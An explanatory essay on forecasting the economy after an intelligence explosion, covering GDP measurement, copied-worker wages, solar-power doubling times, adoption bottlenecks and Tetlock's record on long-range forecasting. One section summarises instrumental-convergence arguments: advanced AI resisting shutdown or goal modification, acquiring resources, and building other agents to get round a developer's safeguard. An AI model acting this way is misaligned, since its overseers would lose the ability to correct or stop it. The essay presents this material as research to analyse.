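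*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites 2026 work by Davidson on how demanding the conditions are for explosive growth when only AI research is automated. These two results are compatible, but a forecaster who accepted both would still have to guess whether the conditions will hold.

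Current data favour the low forecasts, but only weakly. The economist William Nordhaus proposed signs of an approaching economic singularity, such as rising growth, a soaring share of information technology in the capital stock, and machines becoming good substitutes for labour. According to Trammell and Korinek, he found none of them, and extending his analysis to 2025 doesn't change that. The evidence is weak because these tests are good at detecting an explosion that builds up gradually in factories but would give little warning of one that began inside AI laboratories.

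### Why GDP may mislead

Nearly all these forecasts are of real GDP, meaning output adjusted for inflation, or of productivity figures derived from it. Statisticians can't add tonnes of wheat to haircuts, so they average the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its current share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to GDP.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have so much food that more is worth hardly anything to them, so they spend a growing share of their income on music. As the weight on quartets approaches 100%, measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. But everybody still has as much food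 as they would have had without quartets, and they have music as well.

If the quartets then disappear, GDP falls further. People have exactly the food they would have had if nobody had ever invented quartets, but their GDP is lower than it would have been. GDP depends on how the economy got there as well as on what it produces, which is why Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity".

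Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, applies the same idea to an economy with full automation:

1. At first there is one good, and its production grows by 2% a year. So does GDP.
2. Machines take over all production, and a new good becomes available. Productive capacity grows at 30% a year for 14 years. People already have about as much of the old good as they want, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one, until they have 66 units of it for every unit of the old. GDP grows at 30%.
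3. Production of the old good then doubles every year, while production of the new good stands still. Each doubling halves the value of another unit, so the old good's share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is 100% × 1/67, or about 1.5%.

Measured growth ends up lower than before automation, even though machines do everything and one industry doubles its output every year. Without the new good, GDP would grow 100% a year in the final stage, but everyone would be worse off.

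This differs from the familiar complaint that statisticians undercount the benefits of new products, because in Trammell's example they record everything correctly. He also distinguishes it from Baumol's effect, in which existing sectors that resist automation hold growth back. Jess Riedel replied that he thought it was basically Baumol's effect again. He argued that growth slows because people have had enough of one good, and that this has been happening for centuries, so the past is still a reasonable guide. He expected rapid GDP growth as long as some people had unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies. Riedel's point makes very slow measured growth less likely, but GDP would still be a poor measure of how much had changed.

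Valuing everything at fixed old prices doesn't solve the problem either. Trammell imagines someone finding a way to make caviar very cheaply and inventing a car that runs on it. GDP measured at last year's prices might rise enormously, though the world would look much the same.

Trammell doesn't think any of this is a strong reason to expect slow growth. If AI is aligned and lightly regulated and there is no ruinous war, he thinks it much more likely than not that growth would eventually exceed 10% a year, the rate that several East Asian countries sustained while catching up with richer ones. But he warns against treating a forecast of GDP growth as a forecast of how far AI will upset the balance of power or endanger humanity, as some people do. He used to think the link was tighter than he does now. Someone who predicted 30% growth after an intelligence explosion could be right about the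 explosion and the technology but wrong about growth.

### What would narrow the range

Economists can use spending shares, as in the two-task example, to estimate the elasticity without waiting for superintelligence. When AI makes a service such as translation very cheap, they can track the share of income that people spend on it. If the share falls, as it did for food, the elasticity is probably below 1 and the remaining human tasks will hold growth back. If it rises, the higher forecasts become more credible. The result might not apply to every sector, but forecasters could use it in place of a guessed elasticity.

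It would also help to know which tasks machines still can't do, since Jones and Tonetti's two cases differ in whether any are left. Trammell and Korinek point out that counting how many tasks on a standard list of occupations AI can now perform may make full automation look closer than it is, because people keep inventing new and often more complex tasks. They add, however, that a machine with every underlying human ability could do the new tasks too.

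A third measurement is how quickly machines can build more machines. This rate determines growth under full automation, and engineers can estimate it without a theory of consumer behavior. Trammell has begun to examine the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, and so far there is little evidence of an explosion starting there.

For some purposes, Epoch AI proposes forecasting particular technologies instead of GDP. The researcher picks a technology, such as a probe that can copy itself in another star system, assumes how many AI systems there are and what they can do, and estimates how long they would need to build it. Varying the assumptions shows which of them matter. Epoch knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double in weeks.

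Engineers have sometimes done this kind of work well. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch concedes that it chose these cases because they succeeded, and that the failures might look much worse. Both men showed that something was possible but didn't show when anyone would build it.

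## The case that goals, competition and physics fix some outcomes

Several writers have tried to forecast parts of the aftermath from facts that should hold whatever the details. Some of these facts come from physics. Tsiolkovsky's calculation, for example, held no matter who built the rocket, because it depended only on the laws of motion. The writers also rely on the means that almost any capable agent would need, and on how competition affects competitors.

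Such arguments can support claims of different strengths. A bound is a limit on how far or how fast something could go. A tendency is what will happen unless something stops it. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen. People often treat a bound or a tendency as if it were a forecast.

### What almost any agent would need

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He expected these drives to be present "unless explicitly counteracted", but in his talk on the paper, published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he doubted that counteracting them would work. For example, if a developer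 gave a system a revulsion to changing its own code, the system could build other agents to run the improved code for it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so nobody can infer a system's goal from its intelligence. But he thought an observer could still predict something about a system if its designers succeeded in giving it a goal they had chosen, if it was a copy of a human mind and kept human motives, or if nearly every goal gave it reason to seek the same means. His list of such means is close to Omohundro's and adds better technology.

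A system's goal can give it a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. Suppose the goal takes ten years, and the system has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 20% chance if someone switches it off. Staying on raises its chance of success by 70 percentage points. A system whose only goal is to translate a contract by noon has no reason to avoid being switched off once it has delivered the translation.

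The prediction therefore depends on the system having goals that concern the future, as Bostrom acknowledges. He argues that modest goals are less of an exception than they seem. A system whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use distant resources to defend that planet, or to build computers that plan how to use it. Even a system whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check that it had made 32.

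The paperclip argument is fragile, though, because Bostrom's conclusion holds only for a system that maximises expected value and has nothing better to do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system has miscounted, and each check cuts the remaining chance tenfold. The first check lowers that chance by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009, but the chance never reaches zero. If checking has no downside, the system never stops. If each check has a downside equivalent to 0.05 points, it stops after two. A system that stopped when the result was good enough would not keep checking like this.

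Whether AI systems will have far-reaching goals depends on how people build them. There is a commercial reason to expect that some will, since a system that could run a company for ten years would be worth more than one that could only translate contracts. But this expectation is a guess about what developers will want, and it doesn't follow from the thesis.

Predictions are even harder when a superintelligence has rivals. Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would send self-copying probes outwards in a growing sphere applies only if it faces no significant opposition. A latecomer might find that others had already taken everything within reach. An agent that needed partners might even rewrite its own goals so that they could trust it to keep its promises, although the thesis normally predicts that agents will preserve their goals. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how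 the reasoning changes when several superintelligences interact.

Instrumental convergence makes superintelligent behaviour "slightly more predictable", according to a post from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, and that seems about right. It gives reason to expect that agents with long-range goals will tend to gather energy, materials and computing power, whether they want to cure diseases or count grains of sand. But someone who correctly predicted this would still not know whether people would be better off.

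### Copied workers and falling wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) made a much more detailed forecast for Bostrom's second situation, in which the machines are copies of human minds. He imagined that engineers learn to scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer before they learn to design human-level AI. The model, or upload, would behave like the original person, so Hanson could apply economists' and psychologists' existing theories about people to a world full of uploads.

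His main result concerns wages, and his example is a contract lawyer. Some invented figures make the steps easier to follow:

1. There are 100,000 human contract lawyers, who earn $200 an hour. Running an upload costs $2 an hour, including repayments on the loan that bought its hardware.
2. One uploaded lawyer decides that a copy of her would find life worth living on $3 an hour. Investors gladly lend her the money, because a copy who earns $200 can easily repay them.
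3. The same holds for the next copy, so the copying continues and the wage falls.
4. If clients always spend the same total on contract law, the copying stops at about 6.7 million lawyers who earn $3 an hour. Nearly all of them are copies of one woman.

Most people might find this repugnant and refuse to be copied, but their refusal wouldn't hold wages up for long, because those who accept low pay would multiply and displace them in the market. Hanson expected investors to speed this up by looking for capable people with unusually extreme and pliable values. He concluded that Darwinian selection would again become a powerful force in history, because copies inherit their values far more reliably than children do.

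The derivation fails if somebody can limit the copying. Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploads who accepted his reasoning would keep making copies "if not forcibly prevented". Suppose a government, or a cartel of uploads, allows only 1,000 copies. There are then 101,000 lawyers, and with the same demand they earn about $198 an hour, even though the technology and the lawyer's willingness to work for $3 haven't changed.

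*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expanded the argument into a book about emulated people, or "ems". Once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware. He assumes that enough ems will copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his review for Econlib. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan calls that model a colossal failure for biological humans over the centuries since, but thinks it would work for minds that can be copied like software.

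Hanson considers strong limits on copying unlikely, because they would need worldwide coordination and a lot of surveillance. He argued that without a world government, some country would go ahead with copying. This is a political judgement, and it may fit today's world better than the world after an intelligence explosion. A government or company with a large enough lead in AI might be able to run worldwide surveillance cheaply.

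Hanson also assumed that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. That order seems wrong, since AI systems now do part of the research that goes into their successors, while brain emulation remains hypothetical. In 1994 he thought it particularly hard to project beyond the arrival of human-level AI, which is where an intelligence explosion would start. The wage argument still holds if other AI comes first, because it applies to any worker that firms can copy cheaply. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines first raise human wages and can eventually lower them.

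The book's finer details are less secure. Hanson describes the cities, marriages, religion and working hours of ems, often by reasoning that ems would behave as people do because they are copies of people. In a second post at Econlib (2016), Caplan objected that employers would copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with little personal life, so Hanson has most of the details roughly backwards. This objection doesn't weaken the wage result and if anything strengthens it. Long chains of inference are also risky. If twenty independent steps are each 90% likely to be correct, there is only about a 12% chance that all of them are.

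Even the wage result leaves open how far above subsistence wages would be, which matters a great deal to the ems. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) asks whether "somewhat close" to subsistence means 1% above it or 50%. At 50%, an em could spend a third of its income on things other than staying alive.

In an interview on The Not Unreasonable Podcast, Hanson called competition one of the most robust tools for predicting strange worlds. Competition gives a clear tendency here, which is unusually useful because he identified what would stop it. Turning that tendency into a forecast would require estimating the chance that nobody limits the copying.

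### What known physics allows

Exploratory engineering means working out in detail how someone could build a technology that doesn't exist yet, using only known physical laws. Clarke's design, for instance, needed three satellites at fixed points above the equator to relay signals around nearly the whole globe. Tsiolkovsky's central result fits on one line. A rocket that expels its exhaust at speed v, and whose mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns fuel, gains a speed of

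v × ln(m₀/m₁)

A rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 km a second to escape the Earth. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 4.5 km a second, so, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much at launch as it does at the end, which is difficult but feasible. With an exhaust speed of 1 km a second, which is nearer to what gunpowder gives, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much.

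In Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho proposed picking a technology, fixing assumptions about the AI, and estimating the time needed. They say their views are not necessarily Epoch AI's. They were responding to claims such as Ajeya Cotra's that a year or two after superhuman AI agents take over invention, the agents will probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at near the speed of light. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI systems would quickly outstrip human experts, but they object that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the spacecraft would be to build.

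Exploratory engineers usually leave the workforce out of their calculations, but Denain and Ho want to include it. A researcher might assume AI systems that can replace any remote worker, each running on a single H100 (a chip used in data centres), and then ask how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if these systems worked a hundred times faster than people. If even these systems would probably fail to develop it, people who disagree about what follows an intelligence explosion can at least argue about which further ability would let them succeed.

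Denain and Ho selected Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as successes, so we can't infer from them how often such work turns out right. This matters less for a particular design, because engineers can check its arithmetic without knowing how often other futurists were right.

Self-replicating probes are the most ambitious case. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilisation spread across many stars could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources, and that humanity could probably do it too. They worked through the physics using a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for dismantling planets.

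Their subject was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to arise elsewhere but nobody has seen any sign of it. If colonising the universe is easy, the absence of visible colonists is harder to explain. Perhaps no other civilisation exists. But if others became able to spread and chose not to, or died out before they did, then what physics allows is a poor guide to what civilisations do. Bostrom's argument about resources would supply a motive for sending the probes, but only for agents of the sort he describes.

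### How fast solar power could copy itself

Binder's estimate of the physical bound for solar power, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, payback takes ten days. If all the energy from such panels went into making more, their number would double in about a week.

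Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year, largely because most of their mass serves to make them last decades outdoors. Binder designed a system to last one year. The panel is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 km. With today's industrial processes, the payback time for the whole system is about 10 days. However advanced the technology, the chemistry of making the materials limits this design to a payback time of at least about 3 days.

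| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Time to build the factories and process the materials as well | 16 days |

Across Binder's designs, with and without batteries or long lines, doubling times range from 9 to 23 days. Even if every link in the supply chain lost twelve days to transport and waiting, the fastest doubling would take at most about a month.

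These figures assume plentiful robot labour and technologies that nobody has yet deployed at scale. One battery catalyst must last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply, though seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs might avoid caesium.

The estimate is an upper bound on growth, and it considers only energy. Binder thinks chips and robots, which have longer supply chains than plastic film, might be the real constraint. In his model of an economy that uses robots but otherwise present-day techniques, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts the eventual doubling time for physical labour at days or weeks, but only after a slower period in which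 AI systems direct human workers and then robot factories.

### From a bound to a forecast

Binder comes closer to a forecast in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which covers the whole economy using official tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed this method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder finds that if machines did all the work using 2017 production methods, physical output could double roughly every year. If people consumed half of that output, doubling would take 20 months.

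The start would be slower, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. Binder also argues that if one task in twenty could not be automated, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is optimistic, since it assumes that all those workers could learn the remaining task.

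Binder appeals to competition because physics and accounting can't show that anyone would reinvest so much. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output, and few governments would willingly let a rival have that. Binder concedes that people might choose to prevent explosive growth, but thinks that somebody would always be tempted to defect. Like Hanson's derivation, his forecast therefore fails if some authority can make everyone hold back.

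The forecast also depends on AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and Binder says nobody knows whether that will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A doubling of output would not determine who gets it, and the same factories could make houses and hospitals or drones and artillery shells. Binder expects the main constraints on a good outcome to be political.

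## The case that change will be gradual enough to forecast

Binder's robot factories could double their output every year only if people built them, and each would need a site, a permit, a grid connection and customers. People who expect gradual change think steps like these will limit how fast things change, however clever AI becomes. The aftermath would then have no sharp beginning, and forecasters could keep looking a few years ahead, comparing each forecast with what happened and correcting it, as they do now.

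### The slow stages

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this case. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that firms and consumers can use. Adoption is the decision to use those products, after which people still have to change how they work. Even if invention is fast, they expect the later stages to spread the economic and social effects over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so their claim is about the pace of change and allows for a very large eventual effect.

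In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan explained why factories took 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric power source but kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, and this didn't work well. The benefit came once they put power wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around the assembly line. They also had to train, hire and fire workers differently, and governments passed new labour laws. Narayanan thinks even software engineering, which adopted AI early, has not really begun the equivalent reorganisation.

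A lag of that length would help forecasters, because much of the economy of 2045 would depend on inventions that already exist, but they still wouldn't know what people will do with those inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves in a guide to their essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (2025). The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not happen. They call the social effects of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if only today's capabilities spread. On their account, gradual change gives people time to correct their forecasts but doesn't make them more accurate.

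They don't try to forecast what would follow the advanced AI they describe. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like but futile to try to predict computers. This is surprisingly close to Vinge's position, except that they place the limit of forecasting a few decades later.

It is less clear whether the case survives an intelligence explosion. The 2025 guide argued that it would, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so better technical design can't remove them. Narayanan was more cautious in his 2026 keynote, saying the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure both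 self-improvement and the spread of AI, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

### Many local jumps

In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. People were still driving to work, sitting at computers and getting paid much as before. AI had not significantly disrupted employment, productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, and slightly more people worked in long-distance trucking than ten years earlier.

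This is good evidence against the view that the economy would change as soon as machines beat people at something very difficult, but much weaker evidence about the next few decades. Even in Binder's model, explosive growth starts slowly, so people on both sides should have expected the summer of 2026 to look ordinary.

Smith suggested a mechanism in Noahpinion that November. A technology usually does little for an industry until it becomes useful enough to adopt. Productivity in that industry then rises very quickly, but only briefly. Smith cites research that found this pattern in electrification and in machines with built-in information technology, and he calls the jumps "little local Singularities".

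Whether many local jumps add up to steady growth depends on their timing. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important industries, each doubles its output once, when it adopts AI, and people keep dividing their spending among the industries in the same way. If the jumps are spread evenly over 50 years, two industries double their output each year and the economy grows by about 1.4% a year. A forecaster could get that figure roughly right without knowing which industry would adopt AI next. If all 100 jumps come within five years, growth is about 15% a year and then stops.

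An AI system that could do most human work might become worth adopting in many industries at about the same time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil derived an accelerating trend from similar jumps by assuming that each new technology's curve is steeper than the last. Smith doesn't expect a smooth future either. He sees no good reason to believe models in which smoothly improving AI produces smoothly rising GDP, and he had warned in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI might take control of the planet.

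### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Slow adoption is only one possible brake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in 2024 what would hold back even "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
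- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Inherent complexity.** Chaos limits even very powerful AI.
- **Human rules and habits.** Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

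Limits like these help forecasters because they set minimum times. If a drug needs three trials in sequence and each takes two years, it can't reach patients in less than six years, however clever its designer. But only the physical laws are permanent. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits, for instance by replacing animal experiments with work on cells or by making clinical trials less bureaucratic.

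Amodei also thinks that more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. Many past discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei accepts most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor would name, but still expects radical change within five to ten years of powerful AI. He disagrees with them mainly about how quickly those limits will be overcome.

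The Manhattan Project can be read as evidence for or against gradual change. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion piece in News India Times, points out that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. The physicists' ideas were useless without those plants, but the United States still had a bomb about three years after starting the project, so enormous and expensive physical work isn't always slow.

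Extra intelligence may add little on some problems. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, because at some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Narayanan and Kapoor think predicting elections is one of these problems, and that AI will not do meaningfully better at it than teams of trained people. If the evidence supports a 70% chance that a candidate wins, a perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an average Brier score of 0.21, while someone who said 60% would average 0.22. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that humans did not evolve to get good Brier scores, so they are probably not near the limit. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant people with training, data and software, whose abilities don't depend only on biology.

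### A simulated search for discoveries

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Pfizer researcher Luuk uses a simulation to quantify some of these limits. The simulated agent makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another, and some discoveries become possible only after others. In the harder scenarios, there are nine hypotheses that cannot lead to a discovery for every one that might.

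The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk mainly compares a superintelligent agent, with β = 0.9, to a regular agent, with β = 0.1. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent picks a productive one 95% of the time and the regular agent 55%, so superintelligence makes the search only 1.7 times faster. If 1% are productive, the search is about 8 times faster. The speedup can never exceed 0.9/0.1, a factor of 9. Luuk ran each version 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make every discovery available to them.

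| Scenario | Time per test | Speed-up from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already in hand, no added dead ends | 1 | 1.8-fold |
| Digital research | 1 | 8.6-fold |
| Digital research, some steps need approval | 1 | 2.8-fold |
| Physical research | 100 | 8.9-fold |

Waiting for approval reduces a faster agent's advantage because slower agents wait just as long. If one agent needs 90 days to search and another needs 10, and both must wait 30 days for approval, they take 120 and 40 days in total. The faster agent's advantage falls from ninefold to threefold.

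The advantage was largest in the physical scenario, but physical experiments made everything slower. Even a perfect searcher (β = 1) needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario. If a unit is a day, that is about two and a half years compared with nine days.

This result is less favourable to gradual change than it looks. On the same scale, the regular agent would need more than twenty years for the physical research, and most people would call finishing that in two and a half years a sharp break. The ninefold limit is also an assumption, since it comes directly from the two values of β. With a much weaker agent as the baseline, the speed-up was 55-fold, and nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. The agent also tests one hypothesis at a time, whereas Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology are independent enough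 to pursue in parallel. Luuk acknowledges that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, and much of AI research is digital.

### Ways round the bottlenecks

Luuk keeps the length of each test fixed, but AI might shorten it. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter argued that human-like robots could make physical experiments at least ten times faster. Another asked how anyone could be sure that a bottleneck would survive many times more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any topic. A third thought energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beat the top human experts in 2027 and people went as fast as possible. That much energy would be over a million times what sunlight brings to the ground, so nearly all of it would have to come from space. The commenter didn't explain how anyone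 would build the equipment in eight years.

Technical bottlenecks may well give way like this, but political ones are harder to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. A superintelligence might design a better system in an afternoon. Getting every airline and regulator to switch would take longer, unless the superintelligence were also very good at persuading them or could make the change without their consent.

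Some important uses of AI skip ordinary adoption because AI companies invent the systems, build the products and use them in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In February 2026, FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI lab would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. None of this requires a hospital or a bank to change how it works, so slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects of an intelligence explosion but do little to prevent one.

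Armed forces also have strong reasons to adopt AI early, because their rivals might. Hanson doubts that AI's skill at mathematics and coding will carry over to most other jobs. But in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that a single AI far ahead of the others in military and security coding could upset the balance of power. He thinks this is much less of a problem if many companies offer similar abilities. This exception matters for forecasting because power could shift while jobs and productivity figures still looked normal.

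The electricity comparison may also fail for AI systems that can replace whole workers. Narayanan uses it to argue that AI agents, like electric power in the old factories, will not work as drop-in replacements. But an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, train the staff or start a competing company. The owners had to do this themselves, which is largely why the change took 40 years. An AI system that could do any office job could do much of the reorganising too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. If so, the slow spread of today's tools is weak evidence of how fast future systems will spread, because most of today's tools still need a person to run them.

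The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start does not imply that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

### Observations that would decide between the sides

So far, evidence has not brought the two sides closer to agreement. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute depends more on people's views of how technology has changed history than on technical facts. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that each side was becoming more certain of its own interpretation as more data came in.

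Estimates of how fast people are adopting AI differ partly because they measure different things. ChatGPT's growth in its first two months suggests very fast adoption, but AI as Normal Technology points out that the number of users only doubled over the next year. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, though the release of GPT-5 then raised that share sharply. In the United States, 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

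Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 talk at the World Bank, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are already old for such a fast-changing field. If the share of working hours reached 30% within a few years in most occupations at once, it would be hard to argue that AI was spreading as gradually as electricity did. Statisticians would also need to count the work that AI systems do with no person involved, which a survey of workers' hours would miss.

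Hanson argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total earnings (the number of jobs multiplied by the average wage) should have risen noticeably, and they have not. Total earnings are a less decisive test than he implies, because the test assumes that customers buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper, and people didn't respond to cheaper food that way. A better test would be whether companies that produce several times as much code also release several times as many products that people pay for.

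In medicine, the time from a promising molecule to an approved drug would show whether AI is removing its own bottlenecks. If AI systems suggest ten times as many molecules and approval still takes as long as before, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about medicine. If approval times fall by half, it would help to know whether better science or a change in the rules was responsible, since a forecaster could extrapolate gains from better science more safely.

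New companies may give the clearest evidence about AI replacing whole workers. An old insurance company has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before it can make full use of AI, but a new one could start with AI systems in nearly every job. If such companies remain rare, or keep having to hire people, the comparison with electricity's gradual adoption is probably sound. If they start taking customers from established firms in several industries within a year or two of each other, sudden changes in separate industries are happening together, and the past pace of adoption is no longer a good guide.

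## How long-range forecasts, surveys and scenarios have fared

Forecasting a few years ahead and then correcting the forecast still takes some skill at prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured that skill by collecting predictions over twenty years from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, and by 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. His main finding was that the experts were overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, he said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

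The experts' accuracy was low even one or two years ahead and fell only slightly over longer ranges, according to figures from Tetlock's 2005 book that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reported in 2019. For forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years, they missed by about 16. The forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes over the short range and 13% over the longer one. Tetlock has also written that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out, which suggests a larger drop than these figures show.

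Forecasters' accuracy depended more on their style of thinking than on their qualifications or access to secret information. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who drew on many. Even the better group beat simple extrapolation only sometimes and not by much, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The single-idea experts' worse record should worry people who forecast the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, because many of them also reason from one idea, such as competition between copied workers or the slow spread of electricity.

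### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock also put a few much longer-range questions to small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and could not score all the answers until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The forecasters estimated how likely each of about twenty candidates was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change.

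The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The second row shows what someone would have scored by always forecasting the true overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| True overall frequency | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
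| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

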